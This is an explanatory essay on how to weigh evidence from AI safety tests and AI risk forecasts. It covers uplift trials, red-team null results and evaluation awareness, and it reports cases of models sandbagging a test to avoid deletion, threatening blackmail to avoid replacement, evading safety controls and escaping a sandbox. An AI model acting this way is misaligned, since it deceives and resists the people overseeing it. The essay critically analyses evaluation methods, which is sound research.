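A model that doubles novices' success rate from 10% to 20% would still pass about 71% of the time in a study with 50 people per group. The true difference is 10 percentage points, but the observed difference has to reach about 14 to be significant.

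An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the developer. Before the study, the developer states the smallest increase that would matter, called the margin. Afterwards, the developer calculates the largest increase that is plausible given the data, and the claim passes only if this is below the margin. (The full version also checks for a large decrease, which doesn't matter here.) With a margin of 10 points, the claim just passes if 5 of 50 people succeed in each group, because the largest plausible increase is 9.9 points. If 6 of 50 succeed in each group, the largest plausible increase is 10.7 points and the claim fails, even though the groups did equally well.

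| Rule for passing | People per group | Passes if the model makes no difference | Passes if the model doubles the success rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | 50 | 95% | 71% | 1.3 |
| No significant difference, corrected for 20 comparisons | 50 | 99.8% | 95% | 1.05 |
| No significant difference | 200 | 95% | 20% | 4.8 |
| Equivalence, 10-point margin | 50 | 52% | 6% | 9 |
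| Equivalence, 10-point margin | 200 | 95% | 5% | 19 |

A harmless model will fail a small study about half the time under the equivalence rule, so its developer has a good reason to pay for a larger one. Under the usual rule, a developer that only wants to pass has no such reason.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence tests for uplift studies, with the limits fixed beforehand. It also recommends making studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, and reporting both corrected and uncorrected results. But its example of an effect of concern is a fivefold improvement, and a study planned around that figure could easily miss a doubling. A developer that chooses the equivalence limits can still make the test easy to pass by setting them wide.

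### OpenAI's 2024 biology study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early uplift study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group used the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. All of them did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Outside specialists scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

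Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", but added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

OpenAI's study had five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant, for a total of 50 comparisons. If OpenAI corrected for all of them, each had to reach a significance level of 0.1%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that this kind of correction is for researchers who search through many possible effects without a hypothesis, whereas this study had an obvious main question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that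 without the correction, OpenAI would have identified GPT-4 as a potential aid to people planning an attack.

Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. More experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, which Marcus compared to five coins landing the same way up, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group had abler experts by chance, they would have raised all five results. On one task, 4 of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of those five people would be in its group about 17% of the time. Marcus was right, though, that groups of 25 couldn't rule out important help from GPT-4.

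OpenAI conceded much of this. It wrote that common statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, while in this field missing a danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. It also said that nobody yet knew how large an increase would be dangerous. Without knowing that, nobody can choose a sensible margin for an equivalence test.

### What the laboratory trial can rule out

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, at the research organisation Active Site, is the largest of this kind so far. The researchers had expected 18.8% of people to finish the core tasks without language models and 40.4% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Only about 6% of all participants finished, so the trial's chance of detecting the expected effect was far below the planned 90%.

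The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the researchers had set a margin of three times the internet group's rate, the claim that models gave little help would have passed an equivalence test, but it would have failed with a margin of twice that rate. After seeing the low completion rates, the team combined all five laboratory tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

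The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not triple such novices' success, but only weak evidence that they gave no help. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. The models had their safety filters switched off, which made the test harder to pass, but the participants had only four hours of training in using them. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. More skilled users, or people with newer models, might have done better.

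In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. One pointed out that a study has to pick a particular route to causing harm, and finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others. Another expected complete newcomers to AI to show little uplift, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice. A third said that while the team was still designing its experiment, the model began refusing more requests after an update the researchers couldn't reverse.

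The interviewees also worried about cheating, since someone in an internet-only group may be able to open a chatbot, whereas a placebo patient in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. In the example with success rates of 10% and 20%, suppose a quarter of the internet group secretly uses the model and benefits as much as the group given it. The internet group's success rate rises to 12.5%, and the study's chance of detecting the difference falls from 29% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues blocked AI sites on the devices and the network, and only 4 of the 76 people in their internet group later reported using AI. Excluding those four didn't change their conclusions.

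According to Paskov and colleagues, readers often can't tell from a developer's report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they answered multiple-choice questions or planned an attack. Without such details, it's hard to judge whether the study could have found anything.

### No failures in n attempts

Many safety tests have no comparison group. Testers send a model a list of harmful requests and report that it refused them all. If the model fails on a share p of such requests, and each attempt is independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

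(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 520 requests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.6%. If people sent the model a million such requests, it could still fail more than 5,000 times.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how well finding no failures distinguishes a given failure rate from one half as large. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used test AdvBench, finding no failures is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.5 per thousand as at 1 per thousand. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should move from 50% to about 56% confidence in the lower one.

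The same test is informative about more common failures. A clean result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it would raise confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 93%. Even a single failure would favour the lower rate by nearly 7 to 1, because a 1% rate should have produced about five.

| Higher failure rate | Clean prompts needed to double the odds of the lower rate | To multiply them by 10 | To multiply them by 100 |
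|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

How much evidence a developer needs before releasing a model depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous at the start, the evidence has to multiply the odds that it is safe by 100. For harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful response wouldn't double those odds, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A developer would need some other kind of evidence for harms that rare.

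These figures assume independent prompts, but test writers often write many variants of the same request. If prompts come in families of ten and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. Finding no failures also gives no upper bound on how often the model fails when attackers send requests unlike those on the list.

### What a failed attack shows

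In model red teaming, skilled attackers change their approach as they go, so they can find failures that a fixed list of attacks would miss. Developers usually report how often the attacks succeeded. Kaur argues that readers can't interpret a failed attack from that rate alone, and also need to know how often the same attackers succeed against models whose risk is acceptable.

In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, that failure is nine times as likely if the model is acceptable. If the red team also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, perhaps because the scorers counted textbook chemistry as a harmful answer, a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely if the model were acceptable, even though the success rate against dangerous models would still be 90%. Five independent failures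 at these rates would be weaker evidence that a model is acceptable than one failure at the original rates.

The attempts have to be independent. An expert who sends 100 messages, each building on the last reply, has made one attempt. A developer that counts those messages as 100 attempts will greatly overstate its evidence.

A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one. If testers can repeatedly get a dangerous answer, the model can produce it, however many earlier attempts failed. But the answer may add little to what people can find elsewhere. Vaccaro and colleagues note that red-team exercises typically stop once harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely compare that content with what a motivated person could do using ordinary web search.

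### Testers who don't get the model's best performance

A low score may only show that the testers used a capable model badly. If a model solves a hard problem on one attempt in ten, a single attempt will probably fail, but ten independent attempts will include at least one success about 65% of the time. Better instructions, extra software tools or more computing time can make a similar difference. A larger study doesn't fix this, because if every participant uses the model badly, adding more only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

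OpenAI's 2024 study had several such limits. For security reasons, participants could not use web browsing or data analysis inside GPT-4. Sessions lasted at most five hours. The students used the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals, while the experts had a version that answered dangerous questions directly. This might partly explain why the students gained less.

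Independent evaluators often have little time to look for a model's best performance. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran a small number of its own tests. It based its assessment mainly on what it already knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic then reported that METR's findings were consistent with its own. METR's conclusion adds less evidence than a fresh set of tests would, because both conclusions draw on much of the same information.

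### Models that recognise tests

A model may also respond differently when its input looks like a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 test sessions and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, and asked which were tests. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. The experiment measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, so it doesn't show how often they do so unprompted or act on it.

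A model that recognizes it is being tested might behave better because it is being watched, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing set of answers.

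Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal whether it has recognized a test. O'Brien cites results from the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned it in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and mentioned it in 11% of interactions.

Evidence about the effect on behaviour is still thin. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) reports tentative findings from one small experiment. Models received a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with or without a sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark. Adding the sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

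*SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of the others. That comparison is weaker because suspicion was not randomly assigned, and the more obvious tests may also have been easier. In one episode, the model's reasoning mentioned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a test, but the model still carried out the dangerous instruction.

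Anthropic tries to detect whether a model recognizes a test from its internal activity as well as from its text. Another LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), quotes the results for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimated how far those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look slightly safer, much safer or even less safe.

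Suppose an audit catches 80% of dangerous models when they don't recognise it, and 95% of safe models pass. A safe model is then about 4.8 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. If dangerous models recognise the audit 60% of the time and behave safely whenever they do, the audit catches only 32% of them and that ratio falls to 1.4. More prompts of the same kind won't help much, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the rest. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that claims based on safety benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

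### When finding nothing is good evidence

Finding nothing means more if the test included a positive control. For red teaming, Kaur recommends measuring how often the attackers succeed against a model known to have the dangerous ability. Developers often have a suitable model, such as a version without safety training, but they almost never report the result. Amazon's study includes a partial control, since its framework detected material uplift in the radiological part. That makes the biology result somewhat more credible, though the tasks were different. However, a known dangerous model is a poor check on sandbagging if it doesn't try to hide its ability and the new model might.

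Evidence from real use avoids some of the problem with tests. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found no sandbagging, openly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. It did find the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, so the monitoring could detect at least some rare misbehaviour. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing secret side tasks without detection, so the monitoring results are better evidence against clumsy misconduct than against careful deception.

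Null results also deserve weight when the claim is modest enough for the test to support. If a model passes a few hundred independent prompts without a failure, that is good evidence against a failure rate of 1% on similar requests. An equivalence test with 200 people per group can rule out a 10-point increase for people with similar skills using the same model. Both results are only weak evidence for the broader claim that the model is safe.

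A developer should also be willing to accept a bad result from any test if it would have reported a good one. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the model's score fell within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because models had become too good at the test for it to be informative, and because the targets were simulated rather than human. Those criticisms are fair, but the simulated targets would have been just as much of a problem if the score had been low.

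## Tests of AI risk models and forecasts

People who warn that AI is dangerous also choose what would prove them wrong. They can pick a refuting result so far in the future that nothing earlier counts against them, much as a developer can choose a threshold its model is sure to stay below. Some have instead made predictions that anyone can check, and a few have worked with their opponents to find a test.

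### Whether predictions of catastrophe can be refuted

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen asked people who expect AI to kill everyone, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He wrote that they mostly had no answer.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book predicts that AIs trained by methods like today's will end up with alien aims, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about the weaker AIs we already have, and call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). They work at Mechanize, an AI company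 whose critics think its work will help destroy the world, so they have a stake in the argument.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite existing models, including one that resorted to blackmail and one that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are human failings, so these cases fit the theory that AIs have humanlike drives better than the theory that their drives are alien. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think this shows little, because developers keep training chatbots until they sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office of trying to poison everybody.

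We know a lot about why colleagues bring cookies and much less about why a trained AI is polite, which weakens the comparison. But the AI's friendly behaviour should still count as some evidence against the theory. Suppose there was a 30% chance that someone would have caught an AI in a clear plot by now if the theory is true, and a 5% chance if it is false. Catching none then multiplies the odds of the theory by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, which lowers a 50% belief to 42%. Someone whose belief never falls, no matter how many years pass without such a plot being caught, is treating the theory as Adler treated his.

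The book's prediction technically meets Popper's standard, because we could build a superintelligence with current methods and see whether everyone survives. But running that test would be reckless, and if the theory is right, nobody would be left to record the result. The theory is therefore hard to check, which is a reason to have less confidence in it but doesn't make it false.

Confident forecasts of safety also need tests they could fail. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe by releasing successive versions and fixing the problems, and point out that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this, since they expect disaster only when an AI is strong enough to resist correction. If both theories predict well-behaved chatbots in 2026, then observing them has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favors neither theory.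 Barnett and colleagues don't name an incident that would convince them that fixing problems along the way won't work.

They make one prediction that could be checked in time, which is that there will be a long period in which AIs can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world, much as Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer anyone. During that period, people could see whether the fixes keep working. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would help, because an AI that behaves well while it is weak may still turn on people once it is strong.

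### Looking for a test that both sides accept

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The participants were 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended some of them. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts.

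Sceptics and worried participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, they debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

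The participants and organisers thought of about 250 events that might change people's minds, and the organisers turned the best into 37 forecasting questions. All but one resolve by about 2030. These are the median answers to five of them:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: worried group | Chance of the event: sceptics | Risk of catastrophe if it happens: worried group | Risk of catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
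|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
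| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is reasonable, since those people would presumably have seen new evidence, but it makes a poor test because it doesn't specify that evidence. It also wouldn't bring the groups into agreement, because the sceptics' median estimate would stay at 0.1% even if the safety researchers halved theirs.

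The METR question did most to bring the two sides together, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical worried forecaster and a typical sceptic. The worried forecaster started at 22.9% and would move to 30.5% if METR found the dangerous abilities, or to 19.4% if it didn't. The sceptic would stay at about 0.2% either way. The gap would therefore widen from about 23 percentage points to 30 if METR found the abilities, and narrow only if it didn't. Some other sceptics would react more strongly, since their group's median would rise tenfold to 1%.

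Part of the difficulty is that a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of ever putting it at 1%.

The participants also weren't sure what some events would mean. One question asked about two disasters caused by AI, the second larger than the first. When the worried group spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 37% if the disasters happened and 23% if they didn't. When they spent about an hour on the same question, with some clarifications, the median was 17% if the disasters happened and still 23% if they didn't. Either answer could be right, because disasters would show that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into controlling it.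 But a result can't refute people who haven't settled which way it would count. These medians come from a very small group.

The two groups disagreed much less about the next 1,000 years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being in that time. They differed over when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and questions that resolve by 2030 can't do much to settle that difference.

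The definition of catastrophe also affected the size of the disagreement. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and that focusing on it might be misleading. But the two sides still disagreed when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, with medians of 32% and 1%.

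### How the questions have turned out

Most of the questions are still open, but the one about mathematics appears to be settled. It covered the unsolved Millennium Prize problems and Hilbert's problems, and the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, was proved using AI in November 2026. The sceptics had thought such a result twice as likely as the worried group had, though both groups expected it not to happen. The participants had also said in advance that it would hardly affect their risk estimates. The sceptics' median was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't, while the worried group's was 20% and about 24%.

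On the METR question, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) judged in April that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not yet escape and copy itself as a rogue AI would need to. In one test, the model broke out of a restricted environment and emailed a researcher after being told to try to escape, but this falls short of surviving on its own in the outside world. The worried participants have committed to becoming slightly less worried if METR or a similar group still hasn't found the full set of abilities by the end of 2030.

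An earlier tournament by the same institute provides some evidence about which side predicts AI better. In 2022, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, about ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much accuracy about the 2020s should increase our trust in a forecast for 2100.

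### AI 2027 and its self-assessment

In April 2025, a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a leading company fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first months of the scenario with what happened. The group estimated that progress on the numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and it judged most of the other predictions to be on track.

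| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the project averaged its results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as the scenario expected. If each prediction had counted equally, the estimated pace would have been 75% using the mean or 84% using the median. The project averaged within each category first so that computing power wouldn't dominate. That seems sensible, and it made the project's own forecast look worse.

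An error in a graph that readers saw in April 2025 affects a second number. METR measures how long a coding task can be, in terms of the time a person would need, before AI stops completing it reliably. Progress on this measure was 66% as fast as the project's published graph showed, but 104% as fast as a central forecast from the project's model. The project reported both figures, so readers can still judge the project by the graph they saw.

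AI Futures Project also lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research in early 2025. As a result, its estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the start. The project has since suggested that this revision arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

More seriously, the project never said what grade would count as a failure. It checks whether events are roughly following the scenario and, if they are, lengthens or shortens the timetable. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Adjusting the timetable is a good way to update a forecast but a weak way to test it, because most rates of progress fit some timetable. The scenario was also faster than several of its writers expected, so they could read slow progress as support for their private views.

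These results also don't test the most alarming part of the story, that people lose control of AI. Someone who expects people to stay in control could have predicted the same revenue and test scores.

The writers have at least moved their forecasts in both directions. During 2025 they pushed back the date by which they expected AI to automate coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought his median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland made a similar change. One reason was that METR's measure had begun doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had assumed. Another, according to FutureSearch, was that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of how capable an AI must be to reach the milestone. The lower estimate may also be right, but it makes the new forecast harder to compare with the old one.

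### Grades from other people

Outsiders have more reason to be strict, but they face many of the same choices. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 came true in September, and described them as accurate but a few weeks late. But the scenario came out only about four months before August, so the predicted progress took about five months instead of four. That is 80% of the predicted pace, which sounds less accurate than "a few weeks late". The check also used a newer version of one of the benchmarks, on the grounds that the two versions were interchangeable.

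*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) covers 53 predictions. Its author, who has no connection with the AI Futures Project, rated 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The author reports that 51% were confirmed, ahead or on track. Leaving out the 22 predictions without a clear verdict raises that figure to 87% (27 of 31). The author also chose which sentences of the story to count as predictions and used the project's own grades as one reference point. The author hopes the tracker will create a sense of urgency about AI safety.

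People have a lot of leeway in matching real events to a story. For example, Mythos Preview had found software weaknesses by April 2026. The tracker matches these findings to a fictional model from early 2027, which would mean the prediction came true about a year early. FutureSearch compares them with a passage set in late 2025, about an earlier fictional model that is a good hacker because it learned to code, which would make them several months late.

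FutureSearch is only partly an outsider, since its forecasters helped write the original timelines forecast, where they were the most cautious contributors. It admits that a story is hard to score, but some of its comparisons are still generous. In the story, the leading AI company sidelines or dismisses people who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch sees the same political logic in the US government's attempt to exclude Anthropic from federal work, which a judge blocked. A sufficiently detailed story will resemble something in the news, and Popper would have recognised the temptation to count the resemblance as confirmation.

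Other forecasters have reduced this leeway by letting someone else write the questions. Ajeya Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that she registered her predictions for 2025 in a survey run by the organisation Sage. Respondents overestimated the best SWE-bench score for the end of the year (88% against an actual 81%) and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Those errors are easy to see because Sage fixed the measures beforehand.

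An outsider can also make a vague forecast testable. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines that phrase more precisely, so that people can tell whether the prediction has failed, and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic could object that it meant something else, but it would then have to explain what it meant.

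Graders can also commit in advance to what would change their verdicts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a different AI forecast, from 2024, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict. It finds three predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge.

### Early-warning tests for scheming

Risk models also predict which abilities will appear before the dangerous ones, and developers rely on these predictions when they use easy tests as early warnings. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, checked one such prediction about scheming, which is when a model secretly works against its developers or users.

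In May 2024 Apollo wrote tests of two abilities that it thought a scheming model would need: reasoning about itself and keeping track of what people know. In one self-reasoning task, a model has to email a particular word, and must notice that a filter is blocking the word and change the filter. In a task about what people know, a model arranges a party without revealing a surprise. Apollo based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4o on these tests. In December 2024 it published tests of scheming itself, which put models in situations where their assigned goals conflict with what their developers want.

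In *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), Apollo Research ran its early tests and its scheming tests on 22 models, 100 times per test. If the early tests worked, models that scored low on them should also have scored low for scheming. Apollo tried 100 pairs of cut-offs for the two scores at each level of difficulty. Some pairs missed few scheming models, but often only because the scheming cut-off was so high that the prediction was almost trivial. The easy versions of the early tests were somewhat useful, but the hard versions were uninformative or misleading.

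Apollo thinks the hard versions failed because they depended on a single unusual insight. Even very capable models often don't suspect that something is altering their output, so they score zero on the filter task. Some of these models still scheme in the later tests, so a low score was falsely reassuring. The scheming tests also measure both what a model can do and what it tends to do, which makes their results harder to predict.

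The study is small, and Apollo Research describes it as less rigorous than a published paper. But Apollo wrote both sets of tests and had no obvious reason to want the first set to fail. It concluded that the early tests were clearly not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions, and recommended testing directly for the dangerous ability where possible.

### What would show that a model isn't scheming

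Direct tests also have problems. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that many scheming studies relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions. The institute compared these studies to 1970s research in which excited scientists overinterpreted chimpanzees' use of sign language.

The best-known example is an Anthropic experiment that gave models a fictional man's emails, which showed that he planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said that when a model found a harmless alternative, such as emailing the chief executive, the researchers removed it by adding that the executive was on a plane. They continued until the harmful option looked best. Lynch pointed out that the model could still have accepted being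 replaced.

This shows that the models can behave this way under pressure, but not how often or why they would do so without researchers steering them. Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford, told Transformer that scheming requires intent, so a model has to be acting of its own accord. Others defended their work, including Ryan Greenblatt, who objected that critics were lumping his study in with weaker ones. The institute itself had praised that study's control condition.

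People can keep claiming that a model is scheming after almost any test result if nobody has decided beforehand what each result would mean. If the model behaves badly, a sceptic can argue that it was following the prompt or acting out a story, and if it behaves well, someone who is worried can argue that it recognised the test and hid its aims. Both explanations are sometimes true, so each side can reasonably keep its view whatever the result, and the experiment can't settle the dispute.

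Comparing two versions of a scenario is more informative than running a single dramatic one. Suppose researchers test a model on two versions of the same office story, one with a threat to replace the model and one without. If the model is only acting out the story, it should threaten the man about equally often in both. If it is trying to avoid replacement, it should threaten him more often in the version where it faces replacement. Researchers at the AI Security Institute now state hypotheses about models' abilities and tendencies before they design experiments to test them.

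Like other null results, a comparison that found no difference could support only a narrow claim, such as that threatening to replace the model raises its rate of blackmail by less than one percentage point in situations like those tested. Anyone who still suspects hidden aims then has to explain why the model hid them in this test, and should predict where they will appear.

### Attempts, success and harm

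Models of misuse are easier to take apart. In their work on cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues use this formula for each type of attack:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm from each success

They calculate the expected harm with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm is $225 million, so AI adds $125 million. They then multiply the added harm by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less for restricted access, and possibly more for a model that anyone can download.

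| Input | What it can be checked against | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm without AI | Surveys of victims, crime reports and security spending | Estimates of global cybercrime run from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year |
| Chance of success with AI | Trials on simulated company networks | Whether real networks are as easy to attack |
| Number of attempts with AI | Records of attacks, to some extent | How many would have happened anyway |
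| Effect of restricting access | Very little public evidence | Almost everything |

Even the figure in the first row depends on what people count. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses from cybercrime complaints in 2024, about one thirtieth of the $500 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as their central estimate. Complaints miss most of the harm, while the larger figure includes spending on defence. Most of the other inputs are the team's own assumptions, offered as illustrations. The team tried the same approach for biological weapons but decided the evidence was too thin to produce a number.

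Uncertainty grows quickly when people multiply estimates. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27. The chance of success is itself a product, since an attack has to get through every stage. With ten stages, lowering an attacker's chance at each stage from 90% to 80% cuts the overall chance of success from about 35% to about 11%.

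Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* that a single probability can hide this kind of ignorance. Its example is a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. Reporting both numbers would tell a decision-maker more than picking one in between.

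Breaking the forecast into parts still helps, because critics can challenge the success rate without disputing the whole conclusion. Testing the final number is much harder when the harm is rare. A decade without a catastrophe has a 90% chance under a model that predicts one catastrophe per century, and a 99% chance under a model that predicts one per thousand years. Observing such a decade would therefore favour the second model by a ratio of only 1.1.

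### How regulators test a bank's own risk model

Banks' trading models make predictions that can be checked every working day. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, adopted rules that allow a bank to use its own model to estimate the loss its trading should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors then count the exceptions, the days when the bank lost more than that, over the past 250 or so trading days.

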